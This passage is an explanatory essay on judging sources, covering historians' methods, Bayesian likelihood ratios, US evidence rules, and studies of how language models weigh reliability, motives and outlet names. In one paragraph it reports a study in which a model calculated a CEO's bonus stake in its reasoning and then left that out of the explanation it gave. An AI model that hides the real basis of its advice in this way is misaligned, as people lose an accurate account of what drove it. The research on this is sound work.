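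Langlois and Seignobos thought historians tended to overlook carelessness in their sources. They suspected it wherever somebody had to supply information that didn't interest them, as when an official fills in a form or a bored reporter describes a ceremony from the printed programme. They advised historians to distrust any narrative that follows a set formula too closely. The business records exception in US hearsay law rests partly on the opposite idea, that routine makes a record more trustworthy. Both views seem right about some records. Routine helps when somebody will notice a mistake, as with a payroll, but fifty weekly inspection entries that all read "no change" may mean that nobody did the inspections.

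They also asked whether observation alone could have established the fact. It could not establish a private secret, or a claim about a whole population, which an author must infer from a few cases. In the dam dispute, the employee could have seen the owner open the engineer's envelope, but could only infer that the owner understood and believed what was in it. A historian would separate the two, and might trust the employee completely about the observation while doubting the inference.

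### Turning a record into a likelihood ratio

Suppose drilling has later checked eight of the engineer's earlier reports and seven proved right. Dividing 7 by 8 gives a reliability of 87.5%, but eight cases are few. This method would also give any source with a perfect record a reliability of 100%, even after only one case, which would make their next statement certain.

A standard repair starts from a uniform prior, which treats every level of reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the record comes in. Bayes' rule then gives a simple formula, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century:

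*expected reliability = (number right + 1) ÷ (number checked + 2)*

The engineer's expected reliability is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. If there are only two possible answers and the engineer is equally reliable whichever is true, the likelihood ratio of the next report is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A source with four right out of eight has an expected reliability of 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 1, so its next report should not change the probability of either answer.

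| Record | Expected reliability | Likelihood ratio | A claim that started at 10% rises or falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 1 right of 1 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 31% |
| 70 of 80 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 42% |
| 8 of 8 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 1 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 3% |

A source that has been right 70 times out of 80 deserves more weight than one that has been right 7 times out of 8. The percentage is the same, but luck is a less likely explanation for the longer record. A source that is nearly always wrong is also informative, since its reports are a reason to believe the opposite.

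The first row returns to the dispute between the followers of Hume and Reid over how far to trust strangers. Under a uniform prior, the word of someone with no record carries no weight. A follower of Reid would start more generously, for example by treating every stranger as if they had already been right three times out of three. The stranger's word then has a ratio of 4, while a source that was right seven times out of eight has a ratio of 5.5 and one that was right four times out of eight has a ratio of 1.6. The choice of prior matters a great deal for short records, but its effect nearly disappears as the record grows.

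A single score can also hide important differences between sources. Suppose that four of the eight walls were cracked. One engineer found three of the four and raised no false alarms, while another found all four but also reported a crack in a sound wall. Both were right about seven of the eight walls. If we apply Laplace's formula to the cracked and sound walls separately, the next report of a crack has a likelihood ratio of 4 if it comes from the first engineer and 2.5 if it comes from the second. For a report that a wall is sound, the ratios are 2.5 for the first engineer and 4 for the second.

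A source that is right half the time is no better than a guess when there are two possible answers, but it can be useful when there are more. If one of five walls has the crack, and the source's wrong answers fall evenly on the other four, its answer favours the wall it names over any other by 4 to 1. A track record is a guide only to claims of the same kind. The engineer's seven successes with cracks are no evidence of how well the engineer can judge what the owner knew.

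### Do models trust reliable news outlets more?

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models revise their answers more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. They then told it that a named news outlet had given a certain figure, and asked for its answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 4,248 questions came from trivia and common-knowledge collections, people's web searches, US opinion surveys and World Bank statistics.

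The 132 outlets formed six equal groups, one for each combination of three levels of popularity and two of reliability, which let the researchers separate the effects of popularity and reliability. The reliability scores combined ratings from several organisations, which largely agreed, and the popularity scores came from a ranking of websites. The experiment covered 13 models and about 670,000 trials.

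How much a model's position shifted had almost nothing to do with the outlet's reliability. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation ranged from 0.019 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.06 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Across all models, it was 0.03 for reliability and 0.07 for popularity, so both relationships were weak, but popularity's was about twice as strong. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat fame as a sign of trustworthiness. Courts do admit a witness's reputation as evidence, but only a reputation for truthfulness, not fame.

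The correlations probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The questions have answers on very different scales, so even an ideal reader would make large changes on some and tiny ones on others, regardless of the source. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing two outlets that gave the same figure for the same question. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ties count as half and pull the result towards 50%, but they can't fully explain a score this low. Even if half of all pairs were ties, a model that always favoured the more reliable outlet in the rest would score 75%.

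Ashkinaze and colleagues found mixed results when they compared models by size and age, though they conclude that larger and newer models are no better at this. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had correlations of about 0.06, against 0.03 and 0.04 for their smaller versions, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini, and the larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one. Among newer models, GPT-4o improved on GPT-3.5, GPT-5 fell back to 0.03, and two other pairs showed no clear change. Progress was not steady, and every model's correlation was close to zero. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so later models may behave differently.

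### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

A model might fail this test because it doesn't know which outlets are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate the outlet from 0 to 1 before answering again, and told them to change their answers more for reliable sources. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so the models knew something about the outlets but misjudged many of them.

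With this prompt, the correlation between changes of mind and published reliability rose to 0.089. The correlation with the models' own ratings of the outlets was much higher, at 0.46. Much of the remaining problem therefore lay in the ratings, but the models also followed their own ratings imperfectly. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that 0.46 is far below 1, though differences in scale between questions would keep even a consistent model below 1. The 0.46 may also be too high, because the models had already seen the claim when they rated the outlet, and an absurd number in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the change of mind.

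One objection to the main experiment is that it gives the models hearsay. A user says that a newspaper gave a certain figure, and the model cannot check whether it did. A sensible reader might discount all such reports, which would shrink the difference between good and bad outlets. The researchers repeated 2,000 trials each with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini in two new versions. One told the model that it had searched the web and verified the outlet's statement, and the other presented the statement as a search result. The correlations stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, and none differed reliably from the original version or from zero. These results make the objection much weaker, at least for those two small models, although neither model ran a search.

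The choice of sources leaves another doubt, because a newspaper can report politics accurately and have no special knowledge of Angolan schools in 1984. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility may depend on the claim, and they used general news outlets to limit the problem. They also paired outlets with figures regardless of whether the figures were true, so trusting the better outlets would not have made a model more accurate here. The experiment tests whether models follow a principle that holds elsewhere. Users seem to want them to follow it. In a survey of US chatbot users, 96% of the 144 who saw the final wording agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

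A model can make up for poor judgement of sources if it can judge the claims themselves. When shown a contrary claim, GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 53%. But across all models, when a model changed a wrong answer, it moved further from the truth slightly more often than closer to it. Models made better changes on question sets where their first answers were more accurate. Poor judgement of sources does the most damage where a model knows little, because it then has to rely more on the source.

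A source's quality can also affect how confident a model sounds without improving its answers. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions along with evidence that contained the right answer. Both models stated more confidence when the evidence came from a reputable authority than when it came from an anonymous post or a private individual, but their accuracy did not always improve.

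In another test, the evidence gave the right answer but based it only on a guess or a vague memory. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions rose from 67% without evidence to 85%, about the same as with a proper explanation. Its stated confidence was lower, at 84% compared with 94% for the proper explanation, but it used the guess anyway. This did no harm because every guess was right, but Rule 602 would bar a witness who was only guessing from testifying.

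### When the record is on the page

Asking a model about the reputations of 132 outlets tests its memory as well as its judgement. Zhang and colleagues removed the need for memory by writing each source's record into the prompt. In their 500 invented scenarios, two observers disagree, for example about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Later checks had confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports and four of the other's. The researchers asked a model in separate conversations which observer was more reliable and which cabinet held the binder, so that its first answer could not influence its second.

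The following table shows how much the models' choices changed, in percentage points, when the researchers swapped the two records in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. It covers the eight models that nearly always identified the better source. The last column comes from separate conditions, in which two reports were based on either one original record or two.

| Model | Identified the better source | Change when records swapped | Change when reports had separate origins |
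|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

The other five were small open models that identified the better source less reliably. None of those with usable results changed by more than 9 points.

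Qwen3.5-27B's response is still 0.7 points when the few cases in which it picked the wrong source are left out, so those cases don't explain why it is small. Swapping the order of the background record and the new reports, however, moved its choices by 43.7 points. The 99.2% figure also overstates how well it interpreted the records. When both observers had the same record, it never answered that they were equal, whereas Grok 4.3 always did and GPT-6 Sol did 99% of the time.

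The last column shows that a model can ignore track records and still respond to where reports come from, and GPT-5.4 is the clearest example. In a more direct test, adding a second messenger who passed on the same original record moved its choices by 1.3 points, but giving that messenger a separate record moved them by 75.0. The same change moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points, so it can distinguish shared from separate records despite its 0.7 in the table. In the conditions behind the table, the observers either both had good track records or both had chance-level ones. That difference alone moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points, which left little room for separate origins to have an effect. GPT-5.4 responded to separate origins almost as strongly when both observers were right only half the time. By the arithmetic above, this is a mistake, because two independent reports at chance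 accuracy give no more information about the cabinet than one.

### Making models use the record

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models pay more attention to the evidence they already had. They ran all 500 scenarios in five versions: the original, one with irrelevant text added, one that restated the relevant facts in a paragraph just before the question, one that set out the same facts as a ledger organised by source, and one that added a general rule to the ledger. The rule instructed the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether reports were independent and when events happened, without specifying which answer to choose.

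| Change when records swapped, in points | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and organising them as a ledger added little or nothing more. The rule had by far the largest effect. US judges similarly tell juries to consider such things as a witness's memory, contradictions and opportunity to see what happened, but leave the verdict to the jury.

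The smallest model hardly responded to the track records in any version, but it responded to other parts of the rule. The rule raised the effect of a separate original record on the model's choices from 36.2 to 58.2 points. All three models still answered every question correctly when a trusted check had settled the matter, so the added text did not interfere with easy cases.

### Why a larger response can be a worse one

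Zhang and colleagues warn against reading these tables as rankings, with GPT-6 Sol at the top, because relying more on one kind of evidence need not lead to better decisions. A reader with no other reason to prefer either cabinet should switch whenever the records do. But the scenarios also include a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00, which could be a reason to prefer one cabinet when judging where it was at 14:00.

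Suppose a reader starts with odds of 9 to 1 that nobody moved the binder, and then the better observer says somebody did. That report has a ratio of 4 and the other observer's has a ratio of 1, so the odds fall to 9 to 4, and the reader is still 69% confident that nobody moved it. If the observers' track records are swapped, the reader's confidence is 97%. The reader follows Bayes' rule exactly but gives the same answer both times, and so scores 0 points. A reader who started with even odds would switch answers every time and score 100.

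This probably doesn't excuse the two larger Qwen models. Restating the facts gave them no new evidence but changed their choices, which suggests their original answers did not reflect a settled view about how often people move binders. Still, a record of eight cases is fairly weak evidence, and a clear photograph of the binder should usually outweigh it, so a model that always sides with the better record would get such cases wrong.

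The records in these scenarios were also assumed to be true. On the open web, anyone can write that a source has been right seven times out of eight, and Zhang and colleagues note that people could use misleading descriptions of sources to steer a model's judgement. The more weight a model gives to a stated record, the more it matters who compiled it and whether anyone has checked it.

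## Allowing for interest and bias

A source can earn a good track record on matters where it has nothing to gain, and then lie when money depends on the answer. So readers must also consider its interest, meaning what it stands to gain or lose by being believed. A motive to make a claim raises the probability that the source will make it even if it is false. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so the motive lowers the ratio.

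The rival contractor in the dam case would profit from the owner's disgrace. Suppose the rival would accuse the owner with probability 0.9 if the owner knew of the cracks, and 0.6 if the owner didn't. The owner has the opposite motive, and would admit knowing with probability 0.1 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false, and would otherwise deny it.

| Statement | Probability if the owner knew | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | A claim that started at 10% moves to |
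|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival accuses | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| The owner admits | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 36% |
| The owner denies | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 9% |

The owner's denial is almost worthless as evidence, because a guilty owner would very probably have denied it too. The rival's accusation is weak evidence, but it still counts slightly in favour of the claim, and would count against it only if the rival were more likely to accuse an innocent owner than a guilty one. On these figures, the rival's silence would have been stronger evidence against the claim than the accusation is for it, because a rival this eager to accuse would keep quiet with probability 0.1 if the owner knew and 0.4 if not, a ratio of 0.25.

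An admission is strong evidence only because false admissions are rare, and it is hard to be sure how rare they are. If the owner might be covering for a relative who ran the site, the probability of a false admission could easily be 0.05 instead of 0.02, and the ratio would fall from 5 to 2.

### Bias in court

The Federal Rules of Evidence have no rule on bias, but in *United States v. Abel* (1984) the US Supreme Court held that lawyers may still use bias to discredit a witness, as they could before the Rules existed. John Abel was on trial for bank robbery, and an accomplice, Kurt Ehle, testified against him. A defence witness, Mills, then said Ehle had told him of a plan to implicate Abel falsely. The prosecution recalled Ehle to say that all three men belonged to a secret prison gang. According to the US Department of Justice's brief, *United States of America, Petitioner v. John Clyde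 Abel*, the gang's members had sworn to commit perjury for one another.

The court held that shared membership was evidence of bias even without proof that Mills had adopted the gang's principles. A man who had sworn to lie for Abel might well have told Mills's story whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio for that testimony would be close to 1. Ehle also had a motive, since he had pleaded guilty and agreed to testify for the prosecution.

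*Bias Impeachment*, a chapter of a legal treatise, quotes a court's view that proof of bias is "almost always relevant". Lawyers may call other witnesses to prove bias, but if a witness denies having lied in the past, they must generally accept the denial. The difference makes sense because a motive bears directly on today's testimony and an old lie only indirectly.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

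Rule 804(b)(3) makes a hearsay exception for statements against an unavailable speaker's own interest. The statement may harm the speaker's finances, legal claims or liberty. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroborating circumstances that "clearly indicate its trustworthiness". *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* explains that, since that date, judges must assess this from all the circumstances and any evidence for or against the statement. The drafters' note gives the example of a confession by someone other than the accused. The judge should consider when and how spontaneously the person confessed, what motive they had, and whether anything places them near the crime.

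Loyalty is one reason for this caution. In *United States v. Lozado*, Judge Matheson (2015) described the trial of Gregory Lozado, a convicted felon accused of possessing ammunition. Lozado wanted the jury to hear that his brother-in-law had claimed to own it. The trial judge ruled that the statement didn't qualify for the exception, and the jury convicted Lozado. A relative's confession may well be true, but people sometimes take the blame for their family, so harm to the speaker's own interests doesn't fully guarantee that a statement is true.

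A confession can also contain statements that help the speaker. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the parts that incriminate the speaker. Suppose the dam's site manager, now dead, once said, "I hid the inspection report, but the owner told me to." The first half is against the manager's interest, but the second half, which bears on what the owner knew, shifts the blame.

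If the owner is a party to the case, the owner's own admission doesn't need this exception. Rule 801(d)(2) already exempts it, whether or not it was against the owner's interest at the time. The reason is fairness between opponents rather than reliability, since people can hardly complain that they had no chance to cross-examine themselves. An old boast such as "I read every inspection report" would be admissible against the owner, although it was flattering at the time. Since 2024, such statements have also been admissible against someone who takes over the speaker's claim or liability.

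Timing can also show that a motive did not produce a statement. If a lawyer accuses a witness of inventing a story because of a recent motive, Rule 801(d)(1)(B) lets the other side introduce an earlier statement that matches the testimony. The Supreme Court held in *Tome v. United States* (1995) that an earlier statement can be used this way only if the witness made it before the alleged motive arose. Suppose the engineer testifies about the cracks, and the owner's lawyer says the rival paid for this testimony in June. The engineer's note from March rebuts the accusation, because a payment in June can't explain it. A matching note from July would not, because someone who had taken the money would write the same thing.

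### What historians look for

Historians ask whom a document was meant to persuade and what its author wanted from them. Langlois and Seignobos listed common reasons for lying, including practical advantage, loyalty to a group, vanity, the wish to please readers, and the pressure to show that one had followed the rules. Because of that pressure, they remarked, nearly all official minutes misstate something, such as the hour of a meeting or who attended. An engineer required to inspect a dam every Monday would have the same motive to write "Monday" on a note from Tuesday, even with no wish to mislead anyone about cracks.

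The French historian Marc Bloch preferred evidence that people had left unintentionally. In *The Historian's Craft*, written during the Second World War, he contrasted accounts composed for readers, such as the histories of Herodotus, with the papers people produce in their everyday affairs. He thought that most early medieval lives of saints were useless as biography but invaluable as evidence of how people lived and thought when the lives were written, because the writers had no intention of revealing this. Bloch didn't claim that unintentional evidence is always true. A merchant may lie in a business letter, but to deceive a customer rather than historians. In the dam case, an invoice for crack sealant in the owner's accounts might be better evidence than anything the owner or the rival has said since the dam failed.

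New Testament scholars use a test called the criterion of embarrassment, which resembles the rule on statements against interest. John P. Meier set it out in *A Marginal Jew* (1991). The standard example is the baptism of Jesus. John the Baptist baptised people for the forgiveness of sins, and early Christians believed that Jesus was without sin and greater than John, so they had little reason to invent the story. Matthew's gospel adds a protest by John that Jesus ought to be baptising him, and the fourth gospel never describes the baptism at all.

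The main objection is that modern readers can't be sure what embarrassed an ancient author. Mark, probably the earliest gospel, tells the story without a sign of discomfort. An author could also have left out a truly embarrassing episode, so its inclusion may mean it served some purpose. The story that Peter denied knowing Jesus, for example, could have comforted Christians who had given way under persecution. Meier himself warned that Jesus's cry from the cross, "My God, my God, why have you forsaken me?", sounds more embarrassing now than it would have to people who recognised it as the opening of a psalm.

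Political confessions raise the same problem. After the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of French Protestants in 1572, King Charles IX first blamed a feud among the nobility, then announced that he had ordered the killings himself. A king may prefer to look ruthless than powerless, so this confession may have served his interest even though it appears to go against it. The historian has to guess the chance that somebody would say such a thing falsely, which was 0.02 in the dam example. If it were actually 0.08, the ratio would be only 1.25.

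### Do models discount interested sources?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, began with a distinction much like Bloch's. Two players estimated how many more blue than yellow circles were in an image. The second player had a harder image with the same answer, and then saw either deliberate advice from the first player or, by spying, the first player's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like the people in an earlier version of the experiment, moved their estimates further towards a number they had spied than towards one given as advice. They also moved further when the players shared rewards than when they competed.

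The next experiment tested finer judgements. Wu and colleagues used a mathematical model of a speaker who cares partly about the listener and partly about their own gain:

*value of a recommendation to the speaker = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain*

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. A rational listener estimates how likely this speaker would be to recommend the option even if it were poor. A salesman on commission with a λ near 0 would recommend it either way, so his advice has a ratio near 1.

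In three settings (finance, property and medicine), four characters each recommended an option under four different incentives. The language models judged the option after each recommendation. In separate conversations, they rated how trustworthy each character was and how attractive each incentive was. The table shows how closely the models' judgements of the options followed what the rational listener would conclude from those ratings, and how closely they matched human judgements.

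| Model | Correlation with the rational listener | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than the best non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 did fairly well when it received the recommendation itself, at 0.79, but fell to −0.14 when it advised a user who had received it.

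The models did worse on real advertising. The researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models about the product, the channel's trustworthiness and its gain from the deal. The correlations with the rational listener fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but only to 0.31 at best. The models did better on short segments than on long ones, which suggests that the surrounding sales talk distracted them.

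The fall in correlation may exaggerate how much worse the models did. The invented scenarios contrasted very different speakers and incentives, while every YouTube segment was a paid promotion. Correlations tend to be lower when cases differ less, even if the judge is equally careful. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six newer models in a harder situation, without telling them the adviser's motive. The models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead. Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Misleading advice cut this by 40.6 percentage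 points, and honest advice raised it by 19.9.

The models could often tell when advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, the average was −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for honest advice. Yet the models still followed much of the bad advice. Some of Zhang and colleagues' models similarly recognised the better track record and then ignored it. Robinson and colleagues used only 24 tasks, so the figures for any one model in any one setting are rough. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, lost 10 points on the code tasks and 75 on the website tasks, of which there were only four.

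A model may also notice an interest without treating it as a reason for caution. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examined business recommendations that affected a chief executive's bonus. In one trial, the forecast was $30,000 short of the profit target that would trigger the bonus, and ending a research programme would save $75,000. In its recorded reasoning, the model calculated the effect on the bonus and noted that the bonus should not be the main driver, but the explanation it delivered didn't mention the calculation. According to the study, this omission doesn't establish intentional concealment. In other cases, models openly offered the bonus as a business reason for the decision, although a director would normally be expected to set such an interest aside.

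### Models' own leanings

The reader of a source can be biased too. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 1,340 questions about news events from 2024. Each question came with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and the model had to cite them in its answer. The score was the number of left-leaning citations minus the number of right-leaning ones, divided by the total. It ranged from 4.97% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.64% for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o at 9.15%. A score of 10.64% means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning outlet.

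The outlet's name caused most of this preference. The preference shrank when Dai and colleagues removed the outlets' names, and nearly reversed when they swapped the names between the articles. GPT-4o could identify an outlet's political side from its name 99.8% of the time, but could identify an article's side from its text only 64% of the time. Conventional search programs, which match words or meanings, showed much smaller preferences, in both directions.

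*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in twelve mostly small models. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably shifted the choices. Articles with a right-leaning perspective were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smallest models showed weaker preferences, perhaps because they had learned less about the outlets.

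These results are compatible with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that an outlet's reliability hardly affected how far models changed their answers, because those models were weighing a source against an answer they already had. Here the models had to choose between articles on the same event, so even a mild preference for an outlet's name could determine the choice.

Some source preferences were sensible. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Other preferences were fragile and changed with how the source was identified. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle. The preference for left-leaning outlets might partly reflect a reputation for accuracy, since neither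 study separated an outlet's politics from its reliability. The name swaps show that labels affect the models' choices, but they don't establish whether labels should affect them.

Telling the models to be fair did not help. Khan and colleagues' instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Dai and colleagues tried two instructions, and both usually made the imbalance worse, even though one asked the model to analyse each article's political bias first. Removing the outlets' names reduces the imbalance, but it also removes information that a reader needs to tell an established newspaper from an unknown website.

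Companies can also instruct a model to serve their interests. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models with instructions that gently encouraged them to promote a sponsored option, and they recommended it in 17% to 81% of trials. When the user added a short request for a comparison, most of the promotion disappeared. In 1,000 paired trials with ten open models, the model recommended the sponsored option only without the request in 465 pairs, and only with it in 6. Someone who suspects a human adviser of bias can do much the same by asking for the alternatives and their prices before asking for an opinion.

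### Discounting too much

Interested people often know the most, and a reader who rejects everything they say will reject many true claims. English law once required courts to make this mistake. Until 1843, courts refused to hear witnesses with a financial stake in the result, and the parties to most civil cases could not testify until 1851. After Parliament abolished these bars, a witness's interest affected how much weight the testimony received, not whether the court heard it. In the dam case, the old rules would have prevented the owner from testifying, even though the owner is the best source on what they knew.

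Courts can still exclude too much through the hearsay rule. In *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), a man on trial for murdering a policeman wanted three people to testify that another man had confessed to them. Mississippi's hearsay rule had no exception for confessions of crime, so the trial judge kept their evidence out. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The other man had confessed spontaneously to friends soon after the killing, and other evidence supported what he said.

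Historians have warned against the same error. Langlois and Seignobos criticised colleagues who suspected forgery and hidden meanings everywhere, and Bloch thought that doubting everything on principle was no better than believing everything. A practical safeguard is to look for evidence from an interested source that doesn't depend on the source's honesty. If the rival produces a dated photograph of the cracks, an expert can examine it whatever the rival's motives. But the rival probably chose the most damaging photograph, so it makes sense to ask for the others.

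Warnings about a source's interest can lead readers of AI answers to make the same mistake. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes labeling answers that rely on sources with commercial ties. It also recommends adding a note that such ties don't mean the information is wrong, and testing whether the labels harm legitimate content.

Models can become too suspicious when told to be careful. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models estimate a figure from four conflicting sources, one of which sometimes gave impossible statistics. In one version, an analyst claimed to know a company's customer retention to within 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 accounts, a margin more than 50 times too small. The researchers measured reliance on that source on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following this one). When they gave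 the models a checklist of exactly what to look for, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the source fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when its statistics were impossible, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid.

Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. Their figures are a little more encouraging, because in all six models the checklist reduced reliance on impossible statistics relative to valid ones. But good evidence often lost influence too, and a real user wouldn't know in advance which error to put on the checklist.

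Robinson and colleagues measured what models lose by being suspicious of advice. They tried a warning that advice might be manipulative, and a more elaborate method they call a vigilance harness. The harness prompts the model, in separate conversations, for the action the adviser recommends, a rating *v* of that action from −1 to 1, and the action the model would choose without advice. It starts with a trust level of 0.5 and adjusts it according to *v*. It follows the advice only if the trust level exceeds the model's usual success rate without advice, or if the advice matches the model's own choice.

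| | Change with misleading advice | Change with honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | +18.1 points | −15.6 points |
| Vigilance harness | +36.4 points | −17.2 points |

Honest advice had raised the average success rate from about 71% to 91%, and the harness brought it back down to about 74%. It therefore threw away most of the benefit of good advice. The formulas help to explain why. With the settings in the experiment, a favourable first rating raises the trust level to

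*0.5 + v² ÷ 4*

If a model succeeds 70% of the time on its own, the harness would follow the recommended action only if the model rated it at about 0.9 or higher, but the average rating for honest advice was 0.54. In the shopping and coding tasks the model made only one decision, so the adviser had no chance to earn more trust.

The value of this caution depends on how often advisers lie. If every failure is equally bad, the harness improves the average result only when more than about 32% of advisers are trying to mislead, and the simple warning does so only when more than about 46% are. But installing a virus is much worse than missing a bargain, so the harness could be worth using even when fewer advisers are dishonest.

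## When agreement between sources counts as confirmation

The reader now has a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence about the dam and still has to combine them. If the reports are independent, the reader can multiply the ratios. If one report depends on another, multiplying counts some of the evidence twice and can give a badly wrong answer.

### Combining the evidence about the dam

Suppose two reports, E₁ and E₂, both bear on a claim H. Together they multiply the odds of the claim by

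*[P(E₁ | H) ÷ P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, H) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁, not H)]*

The first bracket is the first report's ordinary likelihood ratio. The second is the probability of the second report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, for a reader who already knows about the first report. If only the truth about the claim links the two sources, knowing E₁ doesn't change these probabilities, and the second bracket is the second report's own likelihood ratio. If the second source copies whatever the first one says, it was certain to repeat the report whether or not the claim is true, so the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and the copy adds no evidence.

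In the dam case, the claim is that the owner knew of the cracks, and its prior probability is 10%. We assume that the engineer's note reached the owner's desk and has a ratio of 9, the same as the direct witness earlier. The wire story passed through two tellers, so its ratio is 4.56.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the owner knew, after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's note | 9 | 50% |
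| Wire story | 4.56 | 82% |
| Rival's accusation | 1.5 | 87% |
| Owner's denial | 0.92 | 86% |

A reader who finds the wire story in three newspapers and counts them as three witnesses multiplies the odds by 4.56 three times and arrives at a 99% probability that the owner knew. The calculated chance that the owner didn't know drops from about one in seven to one in 130, although nobody has learned anything new about the owner.

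The 86% figure depends on the four remaining items being independent. If the employee was just repeating what the engineer had said, the wire story adds nothing to the note, and the probability is 58%. If the rival read the story and would have made the accusation whether or not the story was true, the accusation adds nothing, and the probability is 81%.

### What independence requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* states the usual definition, conditional independence, as two equations:

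*P(E₂ | E₁, H) = P(E₂ | H)*

*P(E₂ | E₁, not H) = P(E₂ | not H)*

Reports that are independent in this sense can still be correlated. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out that hearing one fairly reliable witness normally raises our expectation that the next will agree, because both are responding to the same facts. If a claim has even odds and each of two witnesses is right 90% of the time, the second has a 50% chance of saying "yes" before anyone has heard the first, and an 82% chance after the first says "yes". The witnesses are still independent, because someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing from the first witness about what the second will say. So frequent agreement between two newspapers doesn't prove that either copies the other.

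Agreement between independent reports confirms nothing if each report is worthless on its own. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable, provided that each deserves at least a little credence. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that the witnesses need no individual credence, because truth would eventually be the only available explanation of their agreement. Michael Huemer and then Olsson proved that Lewis was right under the definition above. Reports with no individual value have ratios of 1, and multiplying ones together always gives 1. Huemer later doubted that the two equations capture what people ordinarily mean by independence, but they remain the standard definition.

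### Between a copy and a fresh observation

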